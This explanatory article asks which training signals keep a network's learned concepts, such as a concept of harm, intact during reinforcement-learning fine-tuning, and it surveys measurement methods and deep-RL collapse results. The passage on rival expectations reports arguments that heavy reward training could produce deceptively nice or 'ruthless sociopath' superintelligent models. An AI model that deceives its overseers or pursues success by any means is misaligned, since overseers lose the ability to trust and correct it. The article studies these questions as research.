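# Which training signals keep learned concepts intact during reinforcement learning fine-tuning

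## Reward, prediction and the concepts a network has learned

In reinforcement learning fine-tuning, developers adjust a neural network that has already learned from data so that its outputs earn more reward. The reward is a number that may come from a game's score, a model of what people prefer, or a program that checks an answer. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually go through this stage after they have learned to predict text. By then they have learned many distinctions that nobody programmed, such as the difference between French and English, or between a request for a bread recipe and a request for a nerve agent. Reward training changes the same weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) that encode these distinctions, but the reward usually depends on only a few of the distinctions.

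Suppose a language model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones and refuses the harmful ones. Its developers then train it on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. This training includes no harmful requests, but two things could still go wrong. The model's internal activity might stop distinguishing the two kinds of request, or it might distinguish them as well as before while the model answers the harmful ones anyway.

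Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, ran something close to this experiment on four chat models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Both the refusals and the internal separation behind them stayed largely intact. However, they combined the reward with a small penalty for moving away from the original model, so the result can't be attributed to the reward alone.

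### Representations, concepts and prediction

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations. An input's representation is the pattern of activations it produces. Here, a concept is a distinction that the network represents in its activations and that an observer can read from them. To look for a concept of harm, a researcher feeds in many harmful and harmless requests, averages the activations for each group and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction. If new harmful and harmless requests also separate along that direction, the network has the concept in this limited sense, though it may not use it for anything.

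Language models acquire most of their concepts in pretraining, where the only task is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. With $\theta$ for the weights and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, the loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

A token that the model gave probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and a token it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. Text that follows a request for a nerve agent differs from text that follows a request for bread, so a model that distinguishes the two requests predicts both continuations a little better. Prediction is a broad source of concepts because any distinction that helps predict some of the text lowers the loss. An agent in a game can also have a predictive loss, with the next screen or the next internal state as its target.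 Here, a loss counts as predictive if it needs no reward.

### Two kinds of reward gradient

In reinforcement learning, an agent in a state $s$ picks an action $a$ according to its policy $\pi$, receives a reward $r$ and moves to a new state $s'$. The aim is to find a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward often comes only once, at the end of the answer.

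There are two main ways to turn reward into a change of weights. Value learning trains the network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The best-known version, Q-learning, nudges each estimate towards the reward just received plus the best estimate available from the next state:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big].$$

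Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. If the current estimate is 2, the reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the best next estimate is 3, the target is 3.7 and the error is 1.7. With a neural network, the usual loss is the square of that error,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{value}}(\theta) = \big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\bar\theta}(s',a') - Q_\theta(s,a)\big)^2,$$

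where $\bar\theta$ is a copy of the weights that stays fixed during the update. One could fairly object that this is prediction as well. It is, but of future reward only, so a distinction lowers the loss only if it bears on reward. The target also moves as the network learns, because it contains the network's own estimates.

Policy gradient methods skip the estimate of $Q$, or use one only as a helper, and make rewarded actions more likely directly:

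$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}}(\theta) = -\sum_t A_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better an action turned out than expected. Elcock and colleagues used a variant called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which calculates the advantage by comparing several attempts at the same problem. They sampled 16 attempts per problem. If 4 of the 16 are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update.

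Harm does not appear in this sum, so training on mathematics does not reward the model for either keeping or dropping the concept. Any change to the concept is a side effect of changes to weights that it shares with other things.

### How language models meet these losses

After pretraining, most language models go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT): next-token prediction on example answers $y$ that somebody has chosen for prompts $x$.

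$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons. People see two answers and pick the better one, $y^+$, over the worse, $y^-$. A separate reward model $R$ learns to score answers so that the preferred one comes out ahead, usually by minimising $-\log \sigma\big(R(x,y^+) - R(x,y^-)\big)$, where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model then trains to maximise

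$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\,[R(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy from before reward training. The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution over answers is from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. Elcock and colleagues gave each mathematics answer a reward of 1 or 0, and each piece of code a reward equal to the fraction of its unit tests that it passed. The KL penalty is optional in RLVR, and they kept it, with $\beta$ set to 0.005.

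### What "reward versus prediction" runs together

The SFT loss and the policy loss are nearly the same formula. If every advantage is 1, the policy loss on an answer equals the SFT loss on that answer. If rewards of 1 and 0 replace the advantages, a policy gradient step is an SFT step on the model's own correct answers. The methods still differ in where the answers come from and how much weight each receives. For example, GRPO gives failed answers negative weights to make them less likely, whereas SFT on example answers has no failed answers to train against.

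The contrast between reward and prediction combines at least three choices: the target, whose outputs the network learns from, and whether the network starts pretrained or untrained.

| Training | Target | Whose data | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Prediction | Text by others | Untrained |
| SFT on example answers | Prediction | Answers by people or other models | Pretrained |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | Prediction, with reward as a filter | The model's own | Pretrained |
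| RLHF and RLVR | Reward | The model's own | Pretrained |
| Q-learning in a game | Reward | The agent's own play, often from earlier versions of itself | Usually untrained |
| Q-learning with an added predictive loss | Reward and prediction | As above | Usually untrained |

Experiments on language models usually compare RL with SFT, which is itself a predictive loss. Elcock and colleagues found that SFT disturbed a model's concepts more than RL did. This cannot mean that prediction damages concepts in general, because the same loss on other data produced those concepts in the first place. Their comparison changed both the training target and the data. SFT on mathematics also had four times the learning rate and more than twice as many update steps. The RL runs had a KL penalty that the SFT runs in this comparison lacked, and adding a penalty to SFT narrowed the gap without closing it. The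 experiment is therefore a good guide to how two common training methods affect concepts, but it does little to show which difference between them is responsible.

### Four ways to lose a concept

"Losing" a concept can mean several things, and they call for different remedies.

The mildest change is representation drift, in which the same inputs produce different activations than before. Drift can be harmless. If training rotated all the activations in one layer and rotated the next layer's weights to match, every output would stay the same, although a detector fitted to the old activations would fail. Behaviour may also not reveal drift. In the SFT runs of Elcock and colleagues, distance from the original representations kept growing from checkpoint to checkpoint even where the behaviour had partly recovered.

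Feature collapse is more serious. The representation loses distinct directions, so inputs that later layers could once distinguish become hard to tell apart. If a harmful and a harmless request produce the same activations, later layers can't process them differently.

With plasticity loss, a network that has trained for a long time on one objective may become slow to learn new targets, even though its existing concepts are intact. The model in the opening case would still distinguish harmful from harmless, but teaching it a new category of harm would take far more training than it should.

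In the fourth failure, the concept survives but no longer guides behaviour. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) give the clearest reason to take this failure seriously in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that the models still carried an almost unchanged internal signal that those instructions were harmful. The researchers could read harmfulness best at the last token of the user's instruction, and refusal best at the end of the whole prompt, a few formatting tokens later. Elcock and colleagues also measured refusal at the end of the prompt, so what they showed to be intact is probably closer to a readiness to refuse than to a concept of harm.

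Forgetting is a fall in performance on earlier tasks after training on a new one. It could come from drift, collapse or disuse, and a score on the old task is not enough to identify which.

### Two rival expectations

One view is that prediction builds and maintains concepts, while reward only attaches behaviour to them. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, applies a version of this view to the brain. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes his model, in which a learning subsystem gets its contents from experience and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem supplies goals and reward signals. Byrnes holds that an agent can want only what it already has a concept of, and that reward gives value to whatever concept is active when the reward arrives.

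In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the usual machine learning reference, Alex Turner (2022) argues that reward is a poor description of a trained agent's goals. He describes it instead as something that "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" by making certain actions more likely in certain situations. In a footnote, Turner expects updates to build more easily on abstractions that the network already has. For example, an animal that already flees wolves and is then frightened by a bear can learn to flee large furry animals in general.

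Turner's argument supports the first expectation less strongly than people sometimes think. He also says that reward creates new lines of cognition, and in his main example, reward for tidying up strengthens both recognizing trash and grabbing it. He limits the argument to policy gradient methods without a learned model of the environment, and says he had not analysed what changes when the network starts as a pretrained language model. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about Turner's essay, reports an objection from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. That dispute is about what agents come to pursue, and resolving it would not settle whether a concept of harm survives training on mathematics.

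A more quantitative argument supports the first expectation for language models. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, gives a "somewhat-made-up example" in which the chance that a model outputs a correct, difficult proof is $10^{-50}$ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RLHF and 30% after RLVR. With those numbers, pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten, or about 95% of the improvement on a log scale. On this view, post-training mostly favours some pretrained patterns of behaviour over others. Byrnes adds that RLHF uses far less compute than pretraining, and that RLVR uses most of its compute to generate answers and makes relatively few weight updates.

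He also argues for the other expectation, that strong reward training rewrites whatever does not earn reward. In the same essay, he warns that the rule of thumb may fail as RLVR scales up. Niceness, in his account, comes from imitating human text, while RLVR selects for success by any means, so more RLVR makes models more competent but less nice. Byrnes (2026) gives an extreme version of this argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). In a reply below the essay, he imagines millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years, inventing new science. Something has to select which new ideas to keep, he says, and it has to do so based on results. Over the centuries, the influence of pretraining "would get diluted away". A commenter on the essay objects that a system which starts from human imitation might carry human-like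 goals along with it as it improves. Byrnes's scenario assumes that selection lasts long enough to override such goals, which doesn't really refute the objection.

*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, a 2026 forum post, raises a similar worry. Reward is based on outcomes, and a model that is being nice can behave identically in training to one that is being deceptively nice. Reward then has almost no influence over which of the two it strengthens. The post predicts that a model's character will drift during heavy RL, because that training now uses at least as much compute as pretraining, on data unlike the pretraining data. It leaves open whether the characters a model learned in pretraining would still drive its behaviour, since networks that start from random weights can reach superhuman performance by RL alone.

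The two expectations are less opposed than they look, and Byrnes is on both sides. Much of the disagreement is about the amount of RL training, which compute measures poorly. An RL run that spends most of its compute generating answers can match pretraining in compute and still change the weights much less. The expectations also differ in what RL is supposed to rewrite. The concern in Byrnes and the forum post is mainly about motives and character. That concern is closest to the fourth failure and is compatible with every concept surviving, since a model needs an intact concept of honesty to deceive people skilfully.

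A claim that reward training erases the concepts themselves needs a mechanism. Weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, could be one, but at the settings Elcock and colleagues used for mathematics it would shrink an otherwise unchanged weight by less than 0.001% over the whole run. Interference is more plausible, because updates that help with mathematics also move weights that the concept of harm depends on, and nothing in the reward pushes them back. The first expectation, that prediction maintains concepts, doesn't fully account for this stage of training. In the ordinary recipe the predictive loss stops when reward training starts, which leaves only inertia and perhaps a KL penalty to maintain the concepts. The expectation explains least about an agent that begins with random weights and never had a predictive loss. Such an agent has no earlier concepts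 for reward to attach behaviour to, so the reward gradient has to build them.

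## How concept loss is measured

Researchers cannot observe a concept directly, so they infer its loss from a score computed from the network's weights, activations or outputs. Every such score detects some kinds of loss and misses others. Two experiments using different scores can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same network.

### Effective rank

Effective rank is the usual measure of feature collapse. A researcher feeds $n$ inputs through the network, stacks their activations at one layer as the rows of a matrix $\Phi$, and computes its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how far the activations extend along a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is the number of directions it takes to reach 99% of the total:

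$$\text{srank}(\Phi) = \min\Big\{k : \frac{\sum_{i \le k}\sigma_i}{\sum_i \sigma_i} \ge 0.99\Big\}.$$

The singular values 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 sum to 16. The first four make up only 93.75% of that, so the effective rank is 5. The values 15.9, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 also sum to 16, but the first alone makes up 99.4%, so the effective rank is 1.

A later layer with large enough weights could still use a concept that lies along the direction with value 0.04 in the second list, as long as the noise is smaller. The large first value might only reflect an offset that all inputs share, unless the researcher subtracts the mean beforehand. Effective rank is also based on the proportions between values, so it doesn't change when all activations shrink together. Dividing every value in the first list by a million would leave its effective rank at 5.

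*Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, 2022) avoids that last problem with a measure called feature rank, which counts the singular values of $\Phi/\sqrt{n}$ above a fixed threshold $\varepsilon$. If the lists above are those singular values and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the second list has a feature rank of 4 instead of 1, and the shrunken first list has 0 instead of 5. Neither measure depends on which distinctions the directions represent, so a network could replace its concept of harm with a concept of font size without changing either number. Random noise also scores very high on both.

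### Similarity before and after training

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks, takes in the activations of the same $n$ inputs before training ($X$) and after it ($Y$), with the mean of each column subtracted. In its linear form it is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

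where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. There is an easier way to picture it. $XX^\top$ is a table of dot products between every pair of inputs, $YY^\top$ is the same table after training, and CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables. A score of 1 means that the inputs relate to each other exactly as before, up to overall scale.

If training rotates the representation, then $Y = XU$ with $UU^\top = I$, and

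$$YY^\top = XUU^\top X^\top = XX^\top.$$

Rotating a layer's activations or reordering its neurons leaves the table of similarities between inputs unchanged, so CKA is 1. Kornblith and colleagues consider this an advantage, and it is one when comparing separately trained networks, because the order of their neurons is arbitrary. But CKA also stays at 1 when a rotation disables a harm detector, or when it changes the model's behaviour because the later layers have not rotated to match.

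The bigger problem with using CKA to measure the loss of a single concept is that it combines all the variation in the activations into one score. Suppose the activations vary equally along 100 perpendicular directions, and training deletes only the direction that represented the concept of harm. CKA falls to $\sqrt{99/100}$, or about 0.995.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA is also biased upward. Unrelated representations get a positive score, which grows with the ratio of the width $d$ to the number of inputs $n$. For independent Gaussian activations, the chance level is roughly $d/(n+d)$, so two unrelated representations of width 2,000 score about 0.5 on 2,000 inputs. The paper corrects for this by shuffling the rows of $Y$ many times, recomputing the score each time, and setting the zero point from the results. The bias matters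 less when comparing two fine-tuned versions of one model on the same inputs, because the width and sample size are equal, but it matters a lot when interpreting a score on its own, such as reading 0.6 as "mostly preserved".

The nearest-neighbour variant, CKNNA, keeps only pairs of inputs that are close together. Let $m_{ij}$ be 1 if inputs $i$ and $j$ are among each other's $k$ nearest neighbours both before and after training, and 0 otherwise. If $P$ and $Q$ are the centred tables of dot products before and after training, the score is their cosine similarity over those pairs alone:

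$$\text{CKNNA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} m_{ij}\,P_{ij}\,Q_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} m_{ij}\,P_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} m_{ij}\,Q_{ij}^2}}.$$

Neighbour measures have a lower chance level. The simplest measures the share of neighbours that two representations have in common, and Gröger and colleagues derive its chance level as $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours among $n$ inputs, or 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,001 inputs. However, *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) points out that CKNNA ignores the order of neighbours and covers only one neighbourhood size, and that a single extreme input can pull its score towards zero.

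The choice of inputs matters as much as the formula. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used CKNNA to compare RL with SFT because a lower benchmark score might reflect only a mismatch in answer format. They computed it on random Wikipedia paragraphs, which are reasonable inputs for measuring general drift. But few such paragraphs resemble a request for a nerve agent, so a high score would be weak evidence that a concept of harm survived. The distance between old and new activations was a poor predictor of forgetting in their small image-classification experiment, where it explained only 52 to 55% of the variation, compared with 96% for a KL divergence between the models' outputs.

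### Probes and concept directions

A linear probe is a small classifier that tests for one named concept, such as harmfulness. It takes an activation vector $h$ and outputs $\sigma(w\cdot h + b)$, the estimated probability that the input was harmful. After fine-tuning, a frozen probe, which keeps $w$ and $b$ from the original model, tests whether the concept is still encoded along the same direction. A probe refitted to the new activations tests whether the concept is linearly encoded anywhere in that layer. If fine-tuning only rotates the activations, the frozen probe fails, but a refitted probe works as well as before.

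A linear probe trained on 1,000 prompts with 4,096 activations each can almost always separate its training set perfectly, even if the labels are random, so only its accuracy on new prompts is informative. That accuracy can still mislead if the harmful prompts in the dataset are shorter or mention weapons more often, since the probe may have learned length or vocabulary rather than harmfulness. A probe's failure is also ambiguous, because the network might store the distinction in a form that a linear classifier can't separate.

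The difference-of-means direction from the previous section is a simpler alternative with nothing to fit. Elcock and colleagues built theirs from contrasting examples, such as sycophantic and non-sycophantic continuations, and for each concept used the layer where held-out examples separated best. They then calculated a separation ratio,

$$\frac{\lVert\mu_{+} - \mu_{-}\rVert_{\text{after}}}{\lVert\mu_{+} - \mu_{-}\rVert_{\text{before}}},$$

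where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the mean activations of the two classes. A ratio below 1 means that the classes have moved closer together.

The ratio ignores the spread within each class. If the means were 10 units apart with a standard deviation of 2, and are now 5 apart with a standard deviation of 1, the ratio is 0.5 but the classes are as easy to tell apart as before. If the distance stays at 10 while the standard deviation grows to 10, the ratio is 1 even though the classes now overlap badly. The ratio also has no fixed relation to behaviour. Elcock and colleagues found that, across their checkpoints, changes in separation correlated with changes in behaviour at +0.81 for refusal and −0.95 for power-seeking. They suggest that some directions encode the absence of a behaviour, or that the behavioural score runs in the opposite direction. Either explanation is plausible, and in both cases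 readers can't assume that a shrinking ratio means worsening behaviour without checking.

### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

Probes find only the concepts that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a dictionary of directions, called features, from the activations themselves. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features and trains to make that sum match the original. In the version that Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, use,

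$$z = \text{TopK}_k(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature, and researchers interpret it by looking at the text on which it is most active.

Du and colleagues train a single autoencoder on pooled activations from the base model and all its RL checkpoints, freeze it, and track the change in each feature's average activation. They use one autoencoder because feature 500 in an autoencoder trained on the model before RL has no relation to feature 500 in one trained separately on the model after RL. However, if training rotates a concept away from its old direction, the old feature's activation falls even though the concept is intact, much as a frozen probe fails. An unchanged average can also mislead, since a feature might keep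 its average activation while responding to different inputs.

A crosscoder handles two models at once. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, encode the activations of the original model $O$ and the tuned model $T$ into one shared set of features $f$, then reconstruct each model with its own decoder. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty

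$$\beta\sum_k f_k\big(\lVert W^{(O)}_k\rVert + \lVert W^{(T)}_k\rVert\big),$$

where $W^{(O)}_k$ and $W^{(T)}_k$ are feature $k$'s decoder vectors. The normalised relative norm then measures how far a feature belongs to one model:

$$\text{NRN}_k = \frac{\lVert W^{(T)}_k\rVert_1}{\lVert W^{(O)}_k\rVert_1 + \lVert W^{(T)}_k\rVert_1}.$$

A value near 0 means the feature is found only in the original model, a value near 0.5 means both models share it, and a value near 1 means it is found only in the tuned model. Shi and colleagues also train a three-model version, which divides each feature's norm into shares for the base, SFT and RL models.

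The penalty alone can produce an NRN near 0, which looks like a concept that training destroyed, or near 1, which looks like one that it created. A feature that is active at strength $f$, with a decoder vector of length 1 in each model, adds $2\beta f$ to the penalty. Two separate features, one for each model, add the same total, $\beta f + \beta f$, so the crosscoder can split a shared concept into one that looks lost and one that looks new without increasing the loss. The penalty also shrinks decoder vectors. If a concept's proper decoder length in one model is $c$, the loss is smallest at a length of $c - \beta/(2f)$, or at exactly zero when $c$ is below $\beta/(2f)$. A concept that is weak in the original model can then look new in the tuned one. Capping the number of active features, as TopK does, would discourage splitting, because the split pair would use two of the allowed places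 instead of one.

NRN can also make the opposite error and classify a feature as "shared" when it has changed. It compares only lengths, so a feature with a value of 0.5 may point in quite different directions in the two models.

### Tests of plasticity

None of these measures shows whether the network can still learn. For that, Lyle and colleagues define target-fitting capacity. They draw a random function $f$ by initialising a fresh network with random weights, train the network under test to reproduce its outputs for a fixed number of steps, and record the remaining error:

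$$\mathcal{C} = \mathbb{E}_f\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[(g_{\theta'}(x) - f(x))^2\big].$$

Here $g_{\theta'}$ is the network after that extra training, so a higher $\mathcal{C}$ means less plasticity. The targets are random because, in a game where rewards are rare, a network that can output only zero would fit its own targets perfectly and wrongly appear plastic.

How well a network fits new targets depends on how difficult they are relative to the network's size. Lyle and colleagues trained networks on 30 random targets in a row, using 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Small networks got steadily worse at fitting the next target, while networks with around a million weights got better. A large network may therefore pass a test with easy targets and fail one with harder targets.

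A check that takes less compute is to count dormant units, the neurons whose average activation over a batch of inputs is zero or tiny compared with the rest of their layer. A ReLU neuron, a common type, outputs zero and passes back no gradient when its input is negative. If it outputs zero on every training input, gradients from the loss can't reactivate it by changing its own weights. But a neuron that looks dormant on English text may be active on French, and a layer in which every neuron is active can still be useless if they all compute the same thing.

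### Suppression and erasure

Training can change a model's behaviour without changing its representation of a concept, because behaviour depends on every step between input and output. The change may occur only in a late step, such as the choice between possible answers. For example, the models that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned accepted harmful instructions but still represented them as harmful.

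*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) shows that a different prompt can restore capabilities that a model appeared to have lost in fine-tuning. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so if rewording a question brings a skill back, fine-tuning had suppressed the skill rather than erased it. Failing to recover a skill doesn't prove that it was erased, because a prompt nobody has tried might still bring it back.

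Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that the first training steps on a new task often disrupt "task alignment", the model's ability to apply its knowledge to the old task, while the knowledge remains. Freezing the bottom layers considerably reduced this disruption.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer (the architecture of most language models) on invented biographies and then fine-tuned it on new ones. Recall of some old facts collapsed, partly recovered although those facts never reappeared, and then slowly eroded. The collapse came from a shift common to all the old facts, which pushed the model towards the new answers. When they subtracted the shift, the collapse disappeared and only the slow erosion remained. They also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open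 language model, on facts about real products. Its recall of old facts never recovered during training, but most of it came back when they removed a single direction from each weight update. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. So even a drop that lasts to the end of training can be mostly suppression rather than loss.

Fine-tuning can suppress a concept long before erasing it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the deleted rules in their output. For orders of magnitude more steps, they still treated a deleted expression in the context as equivalent to its permitted synonyms, but they eventually lost that ability too. Across a tenfold range of learning rates, the time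 to suppression was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time to erasure was inversely proportional to its square. Lowering the rate tenfold therefore delayed suppression about tenfold and erasure about a hundredfold. This is the pattern to expect if a consistent gradient causes the suppression and accumulated random noise in the updates causes the erasure.

The same order appeared in a model that Luo and colleagues trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. Well before step 100, the model stopped writing French, and its representations of French sentences degraded after that. It recovered French immediately if they reintroduced the language before the representations degraded, but relearning was much harder afterwards. Luo and colleagues place the models of Kotha and colleagues between these two stages, with behaviour already changed and representations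 mostly intact. This reading is persuasive, but all the experiments behind it used SFT. Luo and colleagues' noise argument should also apply to RL, because the standard optimizer, Adam, takes steps of roughly the same size however weak the gradient is.

It also isn't safe to assume that a missing concept has only been suppressed, since it may have been overwritten. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *Forgetting in Language Models* that a small model pretrained on a very large dataset may lack the spare capacity to absorb new information without overwriting old information.

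### What a convincing test needs

To show that a concept survived reward training, a researcher first has to detect it in the trained model with a probe, using inputs the probe wasn't fitted on. The researcher then has to intervene on the concept, because a concept that a probe can detect may not affect the output. Du and colleagues add feature directions to the base model's activations to test whether the features are enough to produce a behaviour, and subtract features from the trained model to test whether the behaviour needs them. They use random directions as a control, since any large enough change to the activations will disturb a model's answers.

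Subtracting the direction for harm should make the model refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse some harmless ones. Finally, the model must be tested on new inputs, with other wordings, other languages and kinds of harm that were absent from the data, because otherwise a model that had only memorised which phrases to refuse would pass.

The combination of results is what separates the ways to lose a concept.

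| What happened | Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Intervention on the refitted direction | Behaviour on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Works | Works | Changes behaviour | As before |
| Harmless drift | Fails | Works | Changes behaviour | As before |
| Concept survives but no longer guides behaviour | Either | Works | Little or no effect | Changed |
| Feature collapse | Fails | Fails | No direction to intervene on | Changed |

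Plasticity loss has no row in the table because it can occur with any of these, and detecting it requires training the network on something new.

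## Learning from reward alone in deep reinforcement learning

Most agents in deep reinforcement learning start with random weights and learn from reward alone. They have no pretrained concepts to lose, so experiments on them can't show directly whether a language model's concept of harm would survive reward training. They do show how well the reward gradient maintains distinctions it built itself. An agent that learned early to distinguish a nearby enemy from a distant one will usually need that distinction for the rest of training. Yet in many experiments, longer training made the network worse at telling situations apart, worse at learning, or both.

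The usual test beds are Atari games, where the agent sees the screen, and simulated robots, where it receives measurements such as joint positions. The standard Atari agent, the deep Q-network (DQN), minimises the Q-learning loss on samples from a replay buffer, a store of its past experience. Rainbow adds several later improvements to DQN.

### Targets made from the network's own estimates

A value network can be viewed as two parts. The layers up to and including the last hidden one turn a state and action into a list of features, $\phi(s,a)$, and the final layer takes a weighted sum of them, $Q(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$. During training, the network learns for a while from targets computed by a frozen copy of itself, then a new copy replaces the old one and the cycle repeats.

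Researchers call this use of the network's own estimates bootstrapping. It can cause problems when combined with gradient descent. In deep networks, feature directions with large singular values grow much faster than those with small ones, so a network trained for a limited time fits its targets mostly with a few strong directions. This is often useful with fixed labels, which still contain any detail the network misses. But in bootstrapping, the next labels come from the simplified network, so they lose some of that detail too.

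The extreme case is an environment with no reward where every state leads back to itself. Apart from the discount, the network is trained to match its own previous outputs. If it reproduces 90% of some difference between two states in each cycle, about 35% is left after ten cycles. Real rewards restore some of the difference, which is why the damage is usually gradual.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a simplified version of this. Let $R$ be the rewards, $P$ the matrix of transition probabilities, and $A$ the smoothing that comes from imperfect fitting. Starting from zero, the estimates after $k$ cycles are

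$$Q_k = A\,(I + S + S^2 + \dots + S^{k-1})\,R, \qquad S = \gamma P A.$$

Suppose $S$ multiplies one direction by 0.9 and another by 0.1. The sum in brackets is 1 along both directions after one cycle, 1.9 and 1.1 after two, and 10 and about 1.1 in the limit. The first direction comes to dominate, and the effective rank tends to fall. But exact value learning with no smoothing shows the same pattern, because states that lead to each other have similar values. We therefore can't tell from the theorem alone whether the falling rank reflects damage or learning, and the case for damage depends on the experiments.

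In the main experiments, Kumar and colleagues trained DQN on fixed recordings of Atari play. After an initial learning period, the effective rank of the last hidden layer fell until only 20 to 100 of its 512 directions were active, and scores generally fell with it. Training on four times as much data did not prevent these declines. When the agent collected its own data instead, making more weight updates per step of play made the rank collapse sooner.

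They also ran controls in a gridworld, a small maze where they could compute the correct values. Training directly on those values gave a much higher rank. Replacing the bootstrapped targets with Monte Carlo returns, the sums of reward that actually followed, prevented the collapse, but starting each cycle with a freshly initialised network did not.

That last control matters most for the choice of training signal because Monte Carlo returns consist only of reward. Training on reward is therefore not enough to cause this kind of collapse, which also requires targets that the network generates itself. GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem, has no such targets because it computes advantages directly from final rewards. This is a reason to be careful about applying Q-learning results to language models.

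### When rewards are rare

An agent that has found no reward yet has the target $\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, and an estimate of zero everywhere fits it perfectly. The network can get there by shrinking its final weights or by shrinking its features. Lyle and colleagues analysed what happens when many output layers with fixed random weights share the same features. In the limit of infinitely many outputs and very small steps, the features follow

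$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = -(I - \gamma P)\,\Phi, \qquad \Phi_t = e^{-t(I-\gamma P)}\,\Phi_0,$$

which goes to zero for every state. For a state that always leads back to itself, with $\gamma$ at 0.99, the features shrink as $e^{-0.01t}$.

The loss shrinks features in every direction when the network has many outputs, but only along the output's weights when it has one. This suggests that QR-DQN, a variant whose many outputs together describe the whole range of possible returns, should be affected most when reward is missing. It was, and its collapse in Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, was the most dramatic in the comparison. Real networks also have ReLU units, which can get stuck at zero once their inputs become small and then negative.

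When every attempt fails, value learning still treats zero as a target like any other, and the loss keeps training the features to predict it, whereas in GRPO a group of failed attempts produces no reward gradient.

Lyle and colleagues also looked at hard Atari games where Rainbow scores below human level. Most agents fell into two clusters, one with low feature rank and less than half the average human score, the other with higher rank and usually higher scores. In one run on Pong, the researchers removed the penalty for conceding a point, so only winning a point gave any signal. The representation collapsed early, and the agent started to improve only after its feature rank had recovered. They conclude that enough rank is necessary for progress but not sufficient.

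The timing fits that conclusion, but the evidence is from a single unlucky run. Alternatively, the agent may have won a few points by chance, and those rewards could have rebuilt the features and taught it to play at the same time.

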